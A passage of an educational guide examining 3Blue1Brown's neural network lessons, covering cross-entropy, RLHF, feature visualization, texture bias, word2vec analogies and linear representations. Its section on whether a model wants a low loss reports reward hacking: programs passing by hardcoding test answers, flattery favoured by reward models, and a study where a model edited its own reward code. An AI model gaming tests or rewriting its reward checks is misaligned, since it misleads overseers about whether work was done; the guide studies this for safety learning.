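The digit lessons use squared error, but language models train on cross-entropy. For a single prediction, this is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the true next token. The loss for a text is the average over its tokens. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, while most training code uses natural logarithms:

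| Probability of the true token | Loss in bits | Loss with natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 0.05 | 4.32 | 3.00 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 4.61 |
| 1/50,257 (equal chances for all GPT-3 tokens) | 15.6 | 10.8 |

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the true token's score before softmax is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. For every other token, the gradient is that token's probability. If the true token has a probability of 0.25, its gradient is −0.75, so a training step raises its score and lowers all the others.

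Cross-entropy also corrects confident mistakes much faster than squared error does. Suppose a sigmoid neuron outputs 0.01 when the target is 1. With squared error, the gradient with respect to its weighted sum is about −0.02, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. With cross-entropy it is −0.99, about fifty times as large.

Sanderson's 2026 lessons approach the formula through compression. In the June lesson, *Reinventing Entropy*, Sanderson asks how far language can be compressed and wants viewers to rediscover the main idea of Claude Shannon's noiseless coding theorem. Under this theorem, the average length of a lossless code cannot be less than the entropy of the source, which is the average of −log₂ p under the true probabilities. Boing Boing's *How Claude Shannon used his wife as a language model in 1950* recounts from the video that Shannon asked his wife Betty to guess each next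 letter of a book, and estimated that English carries about one bit per character. Treating 26 letters and a space as equally likely would take 4.75 bits per character.

In July, *But what is Cross-Entropy?* took up what Sanderson calls the cost of compressing data when "your model of the probabilities is wrong". Suppose that A appears half the time, and B and C a quarter each. The best code gives A one bit and the others two, an average of 1.5 bits, which is the entropy. Someone who wrongly thinks that C is the common letter would give C one bit and the others two. The average is then

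½ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.75 bits

This is the cross-entropy, and the extra 0.25 bits come from using the wrong model. Likewise, training cannot reduce a language model's loss below the entropy of the text.

The third part of the series, *Compression is Intelligence*, does not seem to be out yet. The next item on the website after the July lesson is a guest video on AI-generated images.

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains in full how compression relates to language models. Adding up −log₂ p over a text gives the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions, and arithmetic coding comes within a couple of bits of that total for long texts. Pre-training, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text, therefore directly minimises the length of the compressed text. However, the recipient needs the same model to decode the text, and that model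 can be far larger than the compressed file. The mathematics also does not establish whether good compression amounts to intelligence.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A pre-trained model continues text, so it might follow a question with more questions. Developers train it further to make it an assistant. In *Large Language Models explained briefly*, Sanderson and Sun (2024) call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) "just as important" as pre-training, but they give it only a few sentences, explaining that workers flag unhelpful or problematic predictions and that their corrections change the model's parameters. No lesson in 3Blue1Brown's neural network series focuses on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. This is the largest gap in the series for safety, because these stages shape how a model treats its users, what it refuses to do and how it pursues tasks.

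Supervised fine-tuning is the easiest topic to add for someone who knows the lessons. It usually keeps the cross-entropy loss but trains on example conversations instead of general text, and computes the loss only on the assistant's tokens.

In the standard form of RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The reward model only approximates the judgement of the people who made the comparisons. If those people tend to prefer flattery or confident errors, the reward model will tend to give such responses higher scores.

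Reinforcement learning on reasoning and agent tasks often replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether an answer is correct or a program passes its tests. In a simple version, the model makes several attempts and each one changes the weights by

η × (score − average score) × gradient of log p(attempt)

If one of four attempts passes, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. Each attempt's update is multiplied by its score minus the average, so training makes the successful attempt more likely, with a factor of 0.75, and the others less likely, with a factor of −0.25 each. Apart from this factor, the update is the same as in pre-training, but applied to text the model wrote itself. A program that passes because the expected test answers are written into it also scores 1, so training strengthens that behaviour too.

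Andrej Karpathy's general video introduction to language models, from February 2025, covers much of this. La Passerelle's transcript of the video, *Large Language Models*, lists sections on example conversations for post-training, reinforcement learning, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the advantages and drawbacks of RLHF. The part on reinforcement learning lasts about an hour, which makes it a better supplement for safety students than another lesson on the transformer.

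BlueDot Impact's description of gradient descent as optimising a "reward function" is literally right only for the reward model in RLHF. That model is a reward function, and gradient descent adjusts its weights.

### Whether a model wants a low loss

Sanderson's backpropagation lesson describes derivatives as desires, so an output neuron "wants" to be more active and each image "wants" its own changes to the weights. This shorthand does little harm there. Going from "training reduces the loss" to "the model wants to reduce the loss" is riskier, because the second statement is a claim about what training has produced, not about the training procedure.

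A network trained to reduce a loss need not have reducing that loss as its goal. The digit network, for example, receives only 784 pixel values as input. The training program calculates the loss outside the network and uses it to change the weights, and the loss is no longer needed once training is over. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning. It argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not be aimed at getting reward.

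Models with the same low loss can also have learned different things. In the example with two equal inputs, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give zero loss, but one network relies entirely on the first input and the other on the second. Given a new input of (1, 0), they output 1 and 0 respectively. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues applied this reasoning to goals, distinguishing the training objective from any objective that the trained model itself pursues.

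There is a serious argument, however, that training advanced models on many imperfectly scored tasks could favour a general tendency to seek high scores. Unlike the digit network, these models have been trained on text about how developers train AI, and an agent working on code can often see the tests. Where the score differs from what the designers intended, a model that works out how the task is scored and aims for the score will do better in training than one that aims for the intended result.

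Denison and colleagues tested part of this in 2024. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, beginning with flattery, then gave it a new task where it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It edited this code in 45 of 32,768 trials, without any training on that task. The rate is low and the researchers had designed the earlier tasks to encourage gaming, but the result shows that gaming can spread beyond the tasks on which a model learned it.

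Under both arguments, a model can have an excellent training score and a goal its designers never intended. They differ on how likely that goal is to be the score itself. Researchers can investigate this by keeping the task the same, changing what the model can learn about the scoring, and seeing whether its behaviour follows the task or the score.

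## Layers as detectors of edges, parts and objects

A low loss does not show how a network arrives at its outputs. 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?* proposes an explanation for the digit network before it has been trained. People recognise digits by their parts. A 9, for instance, is a loop with a line below it, and the loop is a ring of short edges. Each neuron in the first hidden layer might therefore respond to one short edge in one place, and each neuron in the second to a larger piece, such as a loop near the top of the image. The output layer would then only need to learn which pieces belong to which digit.

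Sanderson calls this a hope and adds that whether the trained network works this way "is another question". But he also makes the idea sound natural by pointing out that edges are useful for recognising photographs as well as digits, and that speech has a similar structure, with sounds combining into syllables and syllables into words.

### What the digit network learned

In *Analyzing our neural network*, 3Blue1Brown concludes that this network's layers do not act as detectors of edges and parts at all. Sanderson displays the weights of each neuron in the first hidden layer as a 28-by-28 picture. The pictures look almost random, apart from some loose blobs, whereas edge detectors would show short strips. The network is still about 96 per cent accurate, and changes to the hidden layers can raise this to about 98 per cent.

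High accuracy is poor evidence that a network detects edges and loops, because these digits are fairly easy to tell apart without them. A network with no hidden layers gets about 92 per cent right. Each of its outputs depends on a single weighted sum of the pixels, so it can only compare the image with ten fixed patterns of light and dark.

Nothing in the digit network's design favours edges either. An edge is a relation between neighbouring pixels, and as Sanderson points out, the training algorithm ignores which pixels are neighbours. If we shuffled the 784 pixels of every image in the same way, people would see only static, but the network would learn just as well, because each neuron in the first hidden layer has a separate weight for each pixel. For the same reason, what the network learns about a loop in one place does not carry over to a loop elsewhere, and it can easily misclassify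 an off-centre digit.

A viewer who stops after the first lesson will probably remember the edges and loops better than the warning that detecting them was only a hope. That viewer may believe that each neuron has one job a person could name, and that a network that gets the right answers must reach them by steps like ours. Seeing this network confidently label random noise as a 5 is a good way to correct the second belief. On YouTube, this analysis comes late in the second video, *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, so a course that assigns only the first video leaves it out.

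Sanderson defends the example as a design from the 1980s and 1990s that people need to understand before they study convolutional networks. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image, so the same detector applies at every position. The best evidence that layers detect edges, then parts, then objects comes from convolutional networks. Much of it comes from one network, InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), which Google researchers built in 2014 to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection.

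### How feature visualization works

Displaying weights as a picture works only for the first layer, because later weights apply to the activations of other neurons, not to pixels. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, instead search for an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The procedure resembles training, except that it changes the pixels and keeps the weights fixed:

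1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the network and record the neuron's activation.
3. Use backpropagation to calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect that activation.
4. Change all the pixels slightly in the directions that raise it.
5. Repeat, 2,560 times for most of the article's images.

For a neuron in the first layer, this adds nothing to the weight pictures in Sanderson's lesson. A pixel with weight w changes the weighted sum at a rate of w, so the pixel values change in proportion to their weights, and the resulting image looks like those pictures.

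For deeper neurons, the plain procedure produces fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly but means nothing to a person. The three researchers therefore shift, scale and rotate the image by small random amounts before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. They also adjust the image's spatial frequencies instead of its individual pixels, which reduces the fine noise. Some researchers also use a second network, trained on real photographs, to make the image look more natural, but this makes it harder to tell which details come from the neuron and which from the second network.

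The photographs that activate a neuron most contain many things that merely tend to occur together, while optimisation adds only what raises the activation. A single optimised image can still mislead. For one neuron in the middle of InceptionV1, optimisation produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. The researchers then generated several images at once, with an extra term that pushed them to differ from one another. Some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the neuron supported the interpretation that it responds to fur texture, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

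### Curves, cars and dog heads in InceptionV1

In *Zoom In*, the first article in Distill's Circuits thread, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that neurons like these connect into understandable algorithms, which they call circuits. Their best-supported example is a family of curve detectors in an early layer. Each detector responds to curves at a different orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels.

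In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten curve-detecting neurons, focusing on one labelled 3b:379. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated this neuron. The strongest activations came from curves at the expected orientation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. The neuron was active in only 11 per cent of cases and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted the images by how strongly they activated the neuron, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the total. Some of the remaining images turned out to contain faint curves that Cammarata had missed, which partly explains why this share seems low for a curve detector.

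Artificial curves raised a curve-detecting neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average, and their colour and brightness made little difference. When the researchers rotated a photograph of a curve, one detector gradually became inactive as the next in the family became active.

The most demanding test was to build the detectors by hand. In InceptionV1, each curve detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors at every point along its arc, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, used this principle to write the weights of an artificial network. Its neurons responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations approximately as the trained ones do. This is much stronger evidence than a picture, because a wrong account of the algorithm would be unlikely to produce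 a working copy.

There is less evidence for later layers, but it still includes the weights. A car detector in a middle layer has connections from window detectors at the top of its receptive field and wheel detectors at the bottom. Sanderson's loops and lines would work in much the same way, because the parts have to be in the right places. For dog heads, the network has separate pathways over several layers for heads facing left and heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, then meet in neurons that respond to both directions. Olah and colleagues had expected something simpler, such as a neuron that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

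In the next layer, however, InceptionV1 spreads its car feature from one neuron to several that respond mainly to other things, especially dogs, perhaps because this lets it represent more features than it has neurons. Another neuron, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its visualizations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork, but no property common to cats and cars. Polysemantic neurons like this make circuits much harder to read. If two connected neurons each respond to five different things, the connection between them mixes 25 possible relations.

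Researchers can separate some of these meanings by looking at directions instead of neurons. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of InceptionV1. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. The method split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. It also found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the orientations covered by single neurons. These results fit the layered picture well, as long as "detector" can mean a direction as well as a neuron.

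How far these findings extend to other networks is less certain. Olah and colleagues also saw curve detectors in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but they said their evidence that the same features form across models was anecdotal.

### How far the visualizations can be trusted

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether InceptionV1 processes a visualization in the same way as the photographs that the visualization is supposed to explain. They used output neurons because it is known what these should respond to, such as cats for the "cat" output. They generated a visualization for each class, ran it through the network, and compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs. On their scale, 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 as similar as two photographs of different classes.

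The similarity was close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In those first two thirds, the activations produced by a visualization of a cat resembled those produced by photographs of cats about as little as the activations for flowers or pizzas did. Such a visualization may show what would maximise the output, but it is a poor guide to how the network processes a photograph of a cat.

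There is also a mathematical reason to be cautious about visualizations of neurons, since a function's maximum is a poor guide to its other values. The functions x and x¹⁰ both rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, but at x = 0.8 the first is 0.8 and the second is only 0.11. Similarly, two neurons could have identical visualizations and respond quite differently to ordinary photographs. Researchers have even built networks whose visualizations showed unrelated pictures, while their accuracy on photographs hardly changed.

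They advise using feature visualization to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. The evidence for curve detectors meets this standard because it also includes tests with labelled photographs, drawn curves and handwritten weights. Striking images from late layers are not enough on their own.

### Texture and shape

If a network recognised objects by assembling their parts, shape should matter more to it than surface. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images in which the two disagree. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four convolutional networks (CNNs) then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. The percentages count only the answers that matched either the shape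 or the texture:

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

GoogLeNet, the network with the car and dog-head detectors, classified the images by texture more than twice as often as by shape. The two findings are compatible, because a network can contain a shape detector without relying on it much for the final answer.

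Much of the preference for texture comes from the training data, since many ImageNet images can be classified from tiny patches. A network limited to 9-by-9-pixel patches had the correct category among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of the images, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. When Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for one trained on the original photographs.

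Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original conclusion. In the repainted images, the texture filled the background as well as the object, and it often included contours and colours. People also had to answer by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. The new experiment avoids conflicts altogether. It removes one kind of information at a time and measures how much of the original accuracy remains:

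| | Cut into 3 × 3 pieces and shuffled | Cut into 6 × 6 pieces and shuffled | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

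The coarse shuffle mainly disrupts an object's overall shape, and the fine shuffle also breaks up its parts. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks depend mostly on local shape. This would be consistent with a network that detects parts but depends little on how they fit together.

But the columns are hard to compare because the fine shuffle was much harsher than smoothing. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture in an image, while the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The basic ResNet-50 also lost slightly more accuracy from smoothing than from the coarse shuffle, so the results don't show that texture is unimportant to it. Comparing rows is safer because people and networks had the same images. This comparison shows that the basic ResNet-50 relies on local detail far more than people do, that better training removes much of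 the difference, and that the CLIP model comes close to human results.

In the same study, networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture and those trained on medical images relied more on colour, so networks trained on images other than ordinary photographs may not have layers that detect parts.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues asked whether these alterations are meaningless or contain real information about the categories. They altered each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, so that a trained network gave a particular wrong answer, and then made that answer the image's new label. A picture that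 still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat".

They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. Random guessing would get 10 per cent right. The networks got 63.3 per cent right when the wrong labels were random, and 43.7 per cent when the labels followed a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. Ordinarily trained networks got 95.3 per cent right.

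The 43.7 per cent result is more informative. Under a fixed labelling rule, a network that had learned from the visible dogs would wrongly call every dog in the test a cat. The actual network's correct answers must therefore have come from the tiny alterations, which contained patterns that also occur in real cats and help to predict the label. Training a network to classify photographs does not favour ears and tails over such patterns.

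This is a serious problem for feature visualization. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the constraints that make explanations look sensible, including those in *Feature Visualization*, hide patterns that the network uses. A clear picture of an ear may be accurate but still omit part of what drives the classification. Even in curve detectors, a change in a curve's orientation that people can barely see can shift the activation by several standard deviations, according to *Curve Detectors*.

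Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that not every adversarial example exploits a useful pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that exploit blind spots in one set of weights "adversarial bugs". These reveal much less about what networks learn from photographs in general.

### Which networks and layers fit the picture

In a convolutional network, the progression from simple to complex features is partly built in. Early neurons receive only a small area of the image, so they cannot detect a whole dog. A vision transformer does not have this limit. It cuts the image into patches, which it treats much as a language model treats tokens, and its attention heads can combine information from the whole image in the first layer.

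Vision transformers nevertheless learn a similar order of features across their layers. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) examined four of them, each with 12 layers, and labelled every neuron with the best fit from a list of 20,000 common English words. Colours were the main category in the first layer, textures and materials were prominent in the early and middle layers, and objects, plants and animals became dominant later. In the first layer of one model, 19 neurons were labelled "green", whereas labels in late layers rarely occurred more than once or twice. A ResNet-50 followed the same general trend.

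The study kept only the neurons with the most reliable labels, around 320 of the 768 in each layer, so it describes less than half of each network. Its single-word English labels are also too crude for many early visual features, such as a curve at a particular angle. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) found a comparable progression in a vision transformer, from repeating patterns in early layers to fingers, dog ears and odometers in later ones. However, one early feature responds to a position, the last patch in each row of the image, rather than to a visual pattern.

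The layered picture is therefore a good rough guide to networks trained on large and varied collections of photographs, both convolutional networks and transformers. It is best supported in the early layers of convolutional networks, where researchers have rebuilt curve detectors by hand. Middle and late layers contain detectors for parts and objects, but also many neurons with several meanings or no clear one. The picture is weakest as an account of how a network reaches its final answer, since texture, local fragments and patterns people cannot see can all contribute. It also does not fit the small digit network that many learners study first.

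## Word vectors and the "king − man + woman" example

In image networks, a direction often has a clearer meaning than a single neuron. The best-known direction in language runs from "man" to "woman", and many learners encounter it through the example king − man + woman ≈ queen. The example became famous with word2vec, a method Google researchers published in 2013 for turning words into vectors.

### How word2vec learns

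*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described two versions of the method. Skip-gram takes one word and predicts the words around it. Continuous bag-of-words averages the vectors of the surrounding words to predict the one in the middle. Neither has a non-linear hidden layer, so training is fast.

Skip-gram gives every word two vectors, v for when it is the input and u for when it is the word to predict. The probability of finding word c near word w is

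p(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / (sum of exp(u_x · v_w) over every word x)

This is softmax applied to dot products, and training raises the average log probability of the words that actually occur nearby. The sum takes a lot of computation because the vocabulary can contain millions of words. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced a shortcut called negative sampling. For each real pair, such as "king" and "throne", the program draws a few random words, such as "bicycle", then raises the dot product for the real pair and lowers it for the random ones. With a large collection of text, two to five random words per pair are enough.

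"King" and "queen" both occur near "throne", "crown" and "palace", so training pushes their vectors in similar directions, even though nobody labels either word as royal or female.

### The 2013 analogy test

*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) proposed that each relation between words has its own vector offset, which is roughly the same for every pair of words with that relation. It reported that "King − Man + Woman" gave a vector very close to "Queen".

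The word2vec researchers turned this idea into a test of 19,544 questions covering 14 relations, such as capital cities, plurals and comparatives. To answer "big is to biggest as small is to what?", the program calculates biggest − big + small and finds the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. Only an exact match counts, so a synonym is wrong. The best model, a 1,000-dimensional skip-gram trained on six billion words, got 65.6 per cent right, while random guessing would get almost none right.

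The same paper lists less tidy answers. Given copper and its symbol Cu, the method returned "plutonium" for uranium. Given Japan and sushi, it returned bratwurst for Germany, tapas for France and pizza for the United States.

### How the 3Blue1Brown lesson uses the example

In *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*, Sanderson and Sun draw an arrow from "man" to "woman", add it to "king" and search for the closest word. They say this only "kind of" works. In the model they use, "queen" lies a little further away than the arrow suggests, presumably because people do not use the word only to mean a female king. Family words such as "mother" and "father" fit the pattern better.

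The lesson's plural example is stronger evidence for a meaningful direction. Sanderson subtracts the vector for "cat" from the vector for "cats" and calculates the dot product of the result with the vectors for other nouns. Plural nouns consistently score higher than singular ones, and the scores for number words rise from "one" to "four". This tests the direction on many words without searching for a nearest neighbour.

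The standard search excludes the three words in the question from its possible answers. The lesson does not mention this, although it is more important than the caveat about "queen".

### The excluded answers

A small example shows how much the exclusion can matter. Let man be (1, 0.5), woman (1, −0.5), king (4, 1) and queen (3, −2). Then

king − man + woman = (4, 1) − (1, 0.5) + (1, −0.5) = (4, 0)

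| Word | Vector | Cosine with (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| king | (4, 1) | 0.970 |
| man | (1, 0.5) | 0.894 |
| woman | (1, −0.5) | 0.894 |
| queen | (3, −2) | 0.832 |

"Queen" ranks last, and the program returns it only because it removes the other three words, which leaves no alternative in this tiny vocabulary. In a real vocabulary, "queen" must still rank above hundreds of thousands of other words, so a correct answer there shows that its vector is near the result.

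The example also shows that the literal sum can fail even when a gender direction exists. The offset from man to woman is (0, −1), and the one from king to queen is (−1, −3). They are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.95, but the second is about three times as long. Adding the shorter offset to "king" hardly moves it.

The 2013 paper mentions the exclusion only in a parenthesis. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, found that without it, the closest word was the one in the position of "king" in 93 per cent of questions and the one in the position of "woman" in another 5 per cent.

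Linzen then kept the exclusion but left out parts of the sum. In one set of vectors, the full method averaged 60 per cent across the relations. Using king + woman without subtracting "man" gave 31 per cent, and taking the nearest neighbour of "king" gave 24 per cent. The offset therefore helps, but it accounts for much less than the full 60 per cent. It hardly matters for plurals, where the nearest neighbour of a singular noun was the correct plural 70 per cent of the time, and even moving in the opposite direction from the offset gave 45 per cent.

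Reversing the questions lowered accuracy, which should not happen if offsets were constant. On common capitals, accuracy fell from 90 per cent when going from city to country to 53 per cent when going from country to city. For American cities and their states, it fell from 69 to 17 per cent. A constant offset is impossible for these pairs because some cities share a state. If Chicago + v and Springfield + v both equalled Illinois, Chicago and Springfield would have the same vector.

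In *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) used a harder test with 40 relations and 98,000 questions. With vectors from GloVe, a method similar to word2vec, accuracy was 59 per cent for inflections such as "strong" and "stronger", 26 per cent for facts about the world, and 8 per cent for derived words such as "home" and "homeless". The vector arithmetic worked best when the answer was already close to the words in the question.

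They also tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" with ten pairs of verbs. Only "apply" and "reapply" gave the right answer. "Acquire" and "reacquire" led to "fiancée", "tell" and "retell" to "betrothed", and several other pairs to "marries" or "marrying". The prefix "re-" ought to be an easy case for a constant offset because its meaning is so regular.

### "Man is to doctor"

The exclusion has also distorted a public argument about bias. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used analogies to show that word vectors contain gender stereotypes. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated some well-known queries with and without the exclusion:

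| Query | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

With the exclusion, the program cannot return "doctor", which is arguably the unbiased answer, so returning a different word is not evidence of bias. The "doctor" in the last column is also poor evidence of fairness, because without the exclusion the method usually just repeats a word from the question. Removing the exclusion also lowers the method's accuracy on the original 2013 test from 74 to 21 per cent.

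Nissim and colleagues also describe a team that accidentally entered a query about race the wrong way round. The team looked further down the list of answers and still found one that seemed to confirm the stereotype it expected. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases, but they object to measuring bias with analogies because researchers' expectations can too easily influence which query they choose and which answer they report.

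### Why some offsets are parallel

The critiques show that the test exaggerates the regularity, but some of the regularity is real. In 2020, Fournier and colleagues measured the offsets directly and found them closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but still more aligned than offsets between mismatched words. These findings are compatible in 300 dimensions, where a cosine of 0.3 is already about five standard deviations above the average for random directions.

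Rogers and colleagues also tested a method that uses a classifier instead of a single offset. The classifier is trained on examples such as "sister", "wife" and "woman", and the method then looks for the word closest to "king" in the same class. This was much more accurate than the sum, even when the question words were allowed as answers. The vectors can therefore contain information about a relation that a single offset does not recover.

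Theories of why offsets align start from how often words occur together. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that skip-gram with negative sampling approximately compresses a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] = log [p(c | w) / p(c)]

Subtracting the entries for two words cancels p(c):

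PMI(queen, c) − PMI(king, c) = log [p(c | queen) / p(c | king)]

Suppose "she" is eight times as common near "queen" as near "king", and also eight times as common near "woman" as near "man". With base-2 logarithms, both differences are 3. If "throne" is equally common near "king" and "queen", and equally rare near "man" and "woman", both differences are 0. If the ratios matched for every context word c, the two offsets in the table would be identical. The ratios for "album" don't match, because the rock band Queen makes it more common near "queen" than near "king", and no similar effect makes it more common near "woman" than near "man".

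*Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) proposes that the analogy works if "king" and "woman" together predict the same surrounding words as "man" and "queen" together, which makes the two pairs paraphrases of each other. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) tested this on text from Wikipedia. Only 16 per cent of the word pairs that the account requires ever appeared within the same five-word window, but vectors trained with that window still solved analogies about as well as expected. Where the pairs did appear, millions of other pairs were typically better paraphrases than the supposed one. This is strong evidence that paraphrases do not explain success on the analogy test.

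A newer theory relies less on particular word pairs. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) describes each word by a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and assumes that these attributes determine how often words occur together. Parallel offsets follow from this model, even with considerable noise. The model also explains why the offset between "king" and "queen" still matches the one between "man" and "woman" after researchers remove all the pairs for that relation from the text. The pattern comes from the whole vocabulary, so it remains when a few examples are missing.

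### One vector per word or one per context

Word2vec produces static vectors, so each word has one vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. "Queen" has the same vector in texts about monarchs, chess, bees and rock music, and "read" has the same one in the present and past tense. Each word's vector is therefore a compromise between all its uses.

A transformer also begins with a static table, its embeddings, but attention then changes each vector according to the surrounding text. Interpretability researchers mostly study the resulting vectors, which are called contextual.

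The king example is therefore weak evidence of how a transformer represents a king in a particular sentence. Sanderson and Sun point out in the video that the model in the animation is "not a transformer". But the example appears in the explanation of GPT-3's embedding table, so a viewer could assume that Sanderson had tested it on that table. A transformer's table also holds tokens, so a word that is split into several tokens has no single embedding to add or subtract.

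Researchers usually find a direction in contextual vectors by comparing whole texts. They might average a layer's activations over many positive film reviews, do the same for negative ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result is again an offset, but it is specific to that layer and depends on the texts they chose.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. The strong version applies this to all features, and the weak version to some. Elhage and colleagues popularized the term in 2022 with their work on toy models. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

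Much of the evidence comes from linear probes. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a small transformer that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99 per cent. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other by swapping the labels every turn. A linear probe cannot do this because it only computes a weighted sum. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong feature.

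A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. Steering tests whether it does by adding a direction to the activations and observing the output. In 2024, Anthropic researchers strengthened a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge. Other researchers have steered the sentiment of text similarly.

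Probing and steering can require different directions. Suppose an activation is z₁(1, 0) + z₂(0.8, 0.6), where z₁ and z₂ are the strengths of two features. Adding (1, 0) strengthens only the first feature, but the activation's dot product with (1, 0) is z₁ + 0.8z₂, which mixes the two. To measure z₁ alone, a probe must use the direction (1, −1.33), which is perpendicular to (0.8, 0.6).

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim that features are represented linearly from the claim that a linear probe can read them out. It proves that even when both hold, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because that many directions can be nearly perpendicular. This is a theoretical result about what is possible, so experiments are still needed to show what trained models do.

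The survey by Lee and colleagues includes these findings:

| Form of the representation | Feature | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Sentiment of film reviews | GPT-2 small, Pythia |
| Direction | Latitude and longitude of places | Llama 2, Pythia |
| Circle | Days of the week, months | GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B |
| Spiral | Numbers in two-digit addition | GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 3 8B |
| Concentric layers | Position of a token | GRU, an older kind of network |
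| No direction found | Link between a company and its chief executive | GPT-J, OLMo 7B |

The study in the last row did find directions for relations whose words often occur together, such as countries and their capitals. This fits the theories that word2vec's parallel offsets come from co-occurrence.

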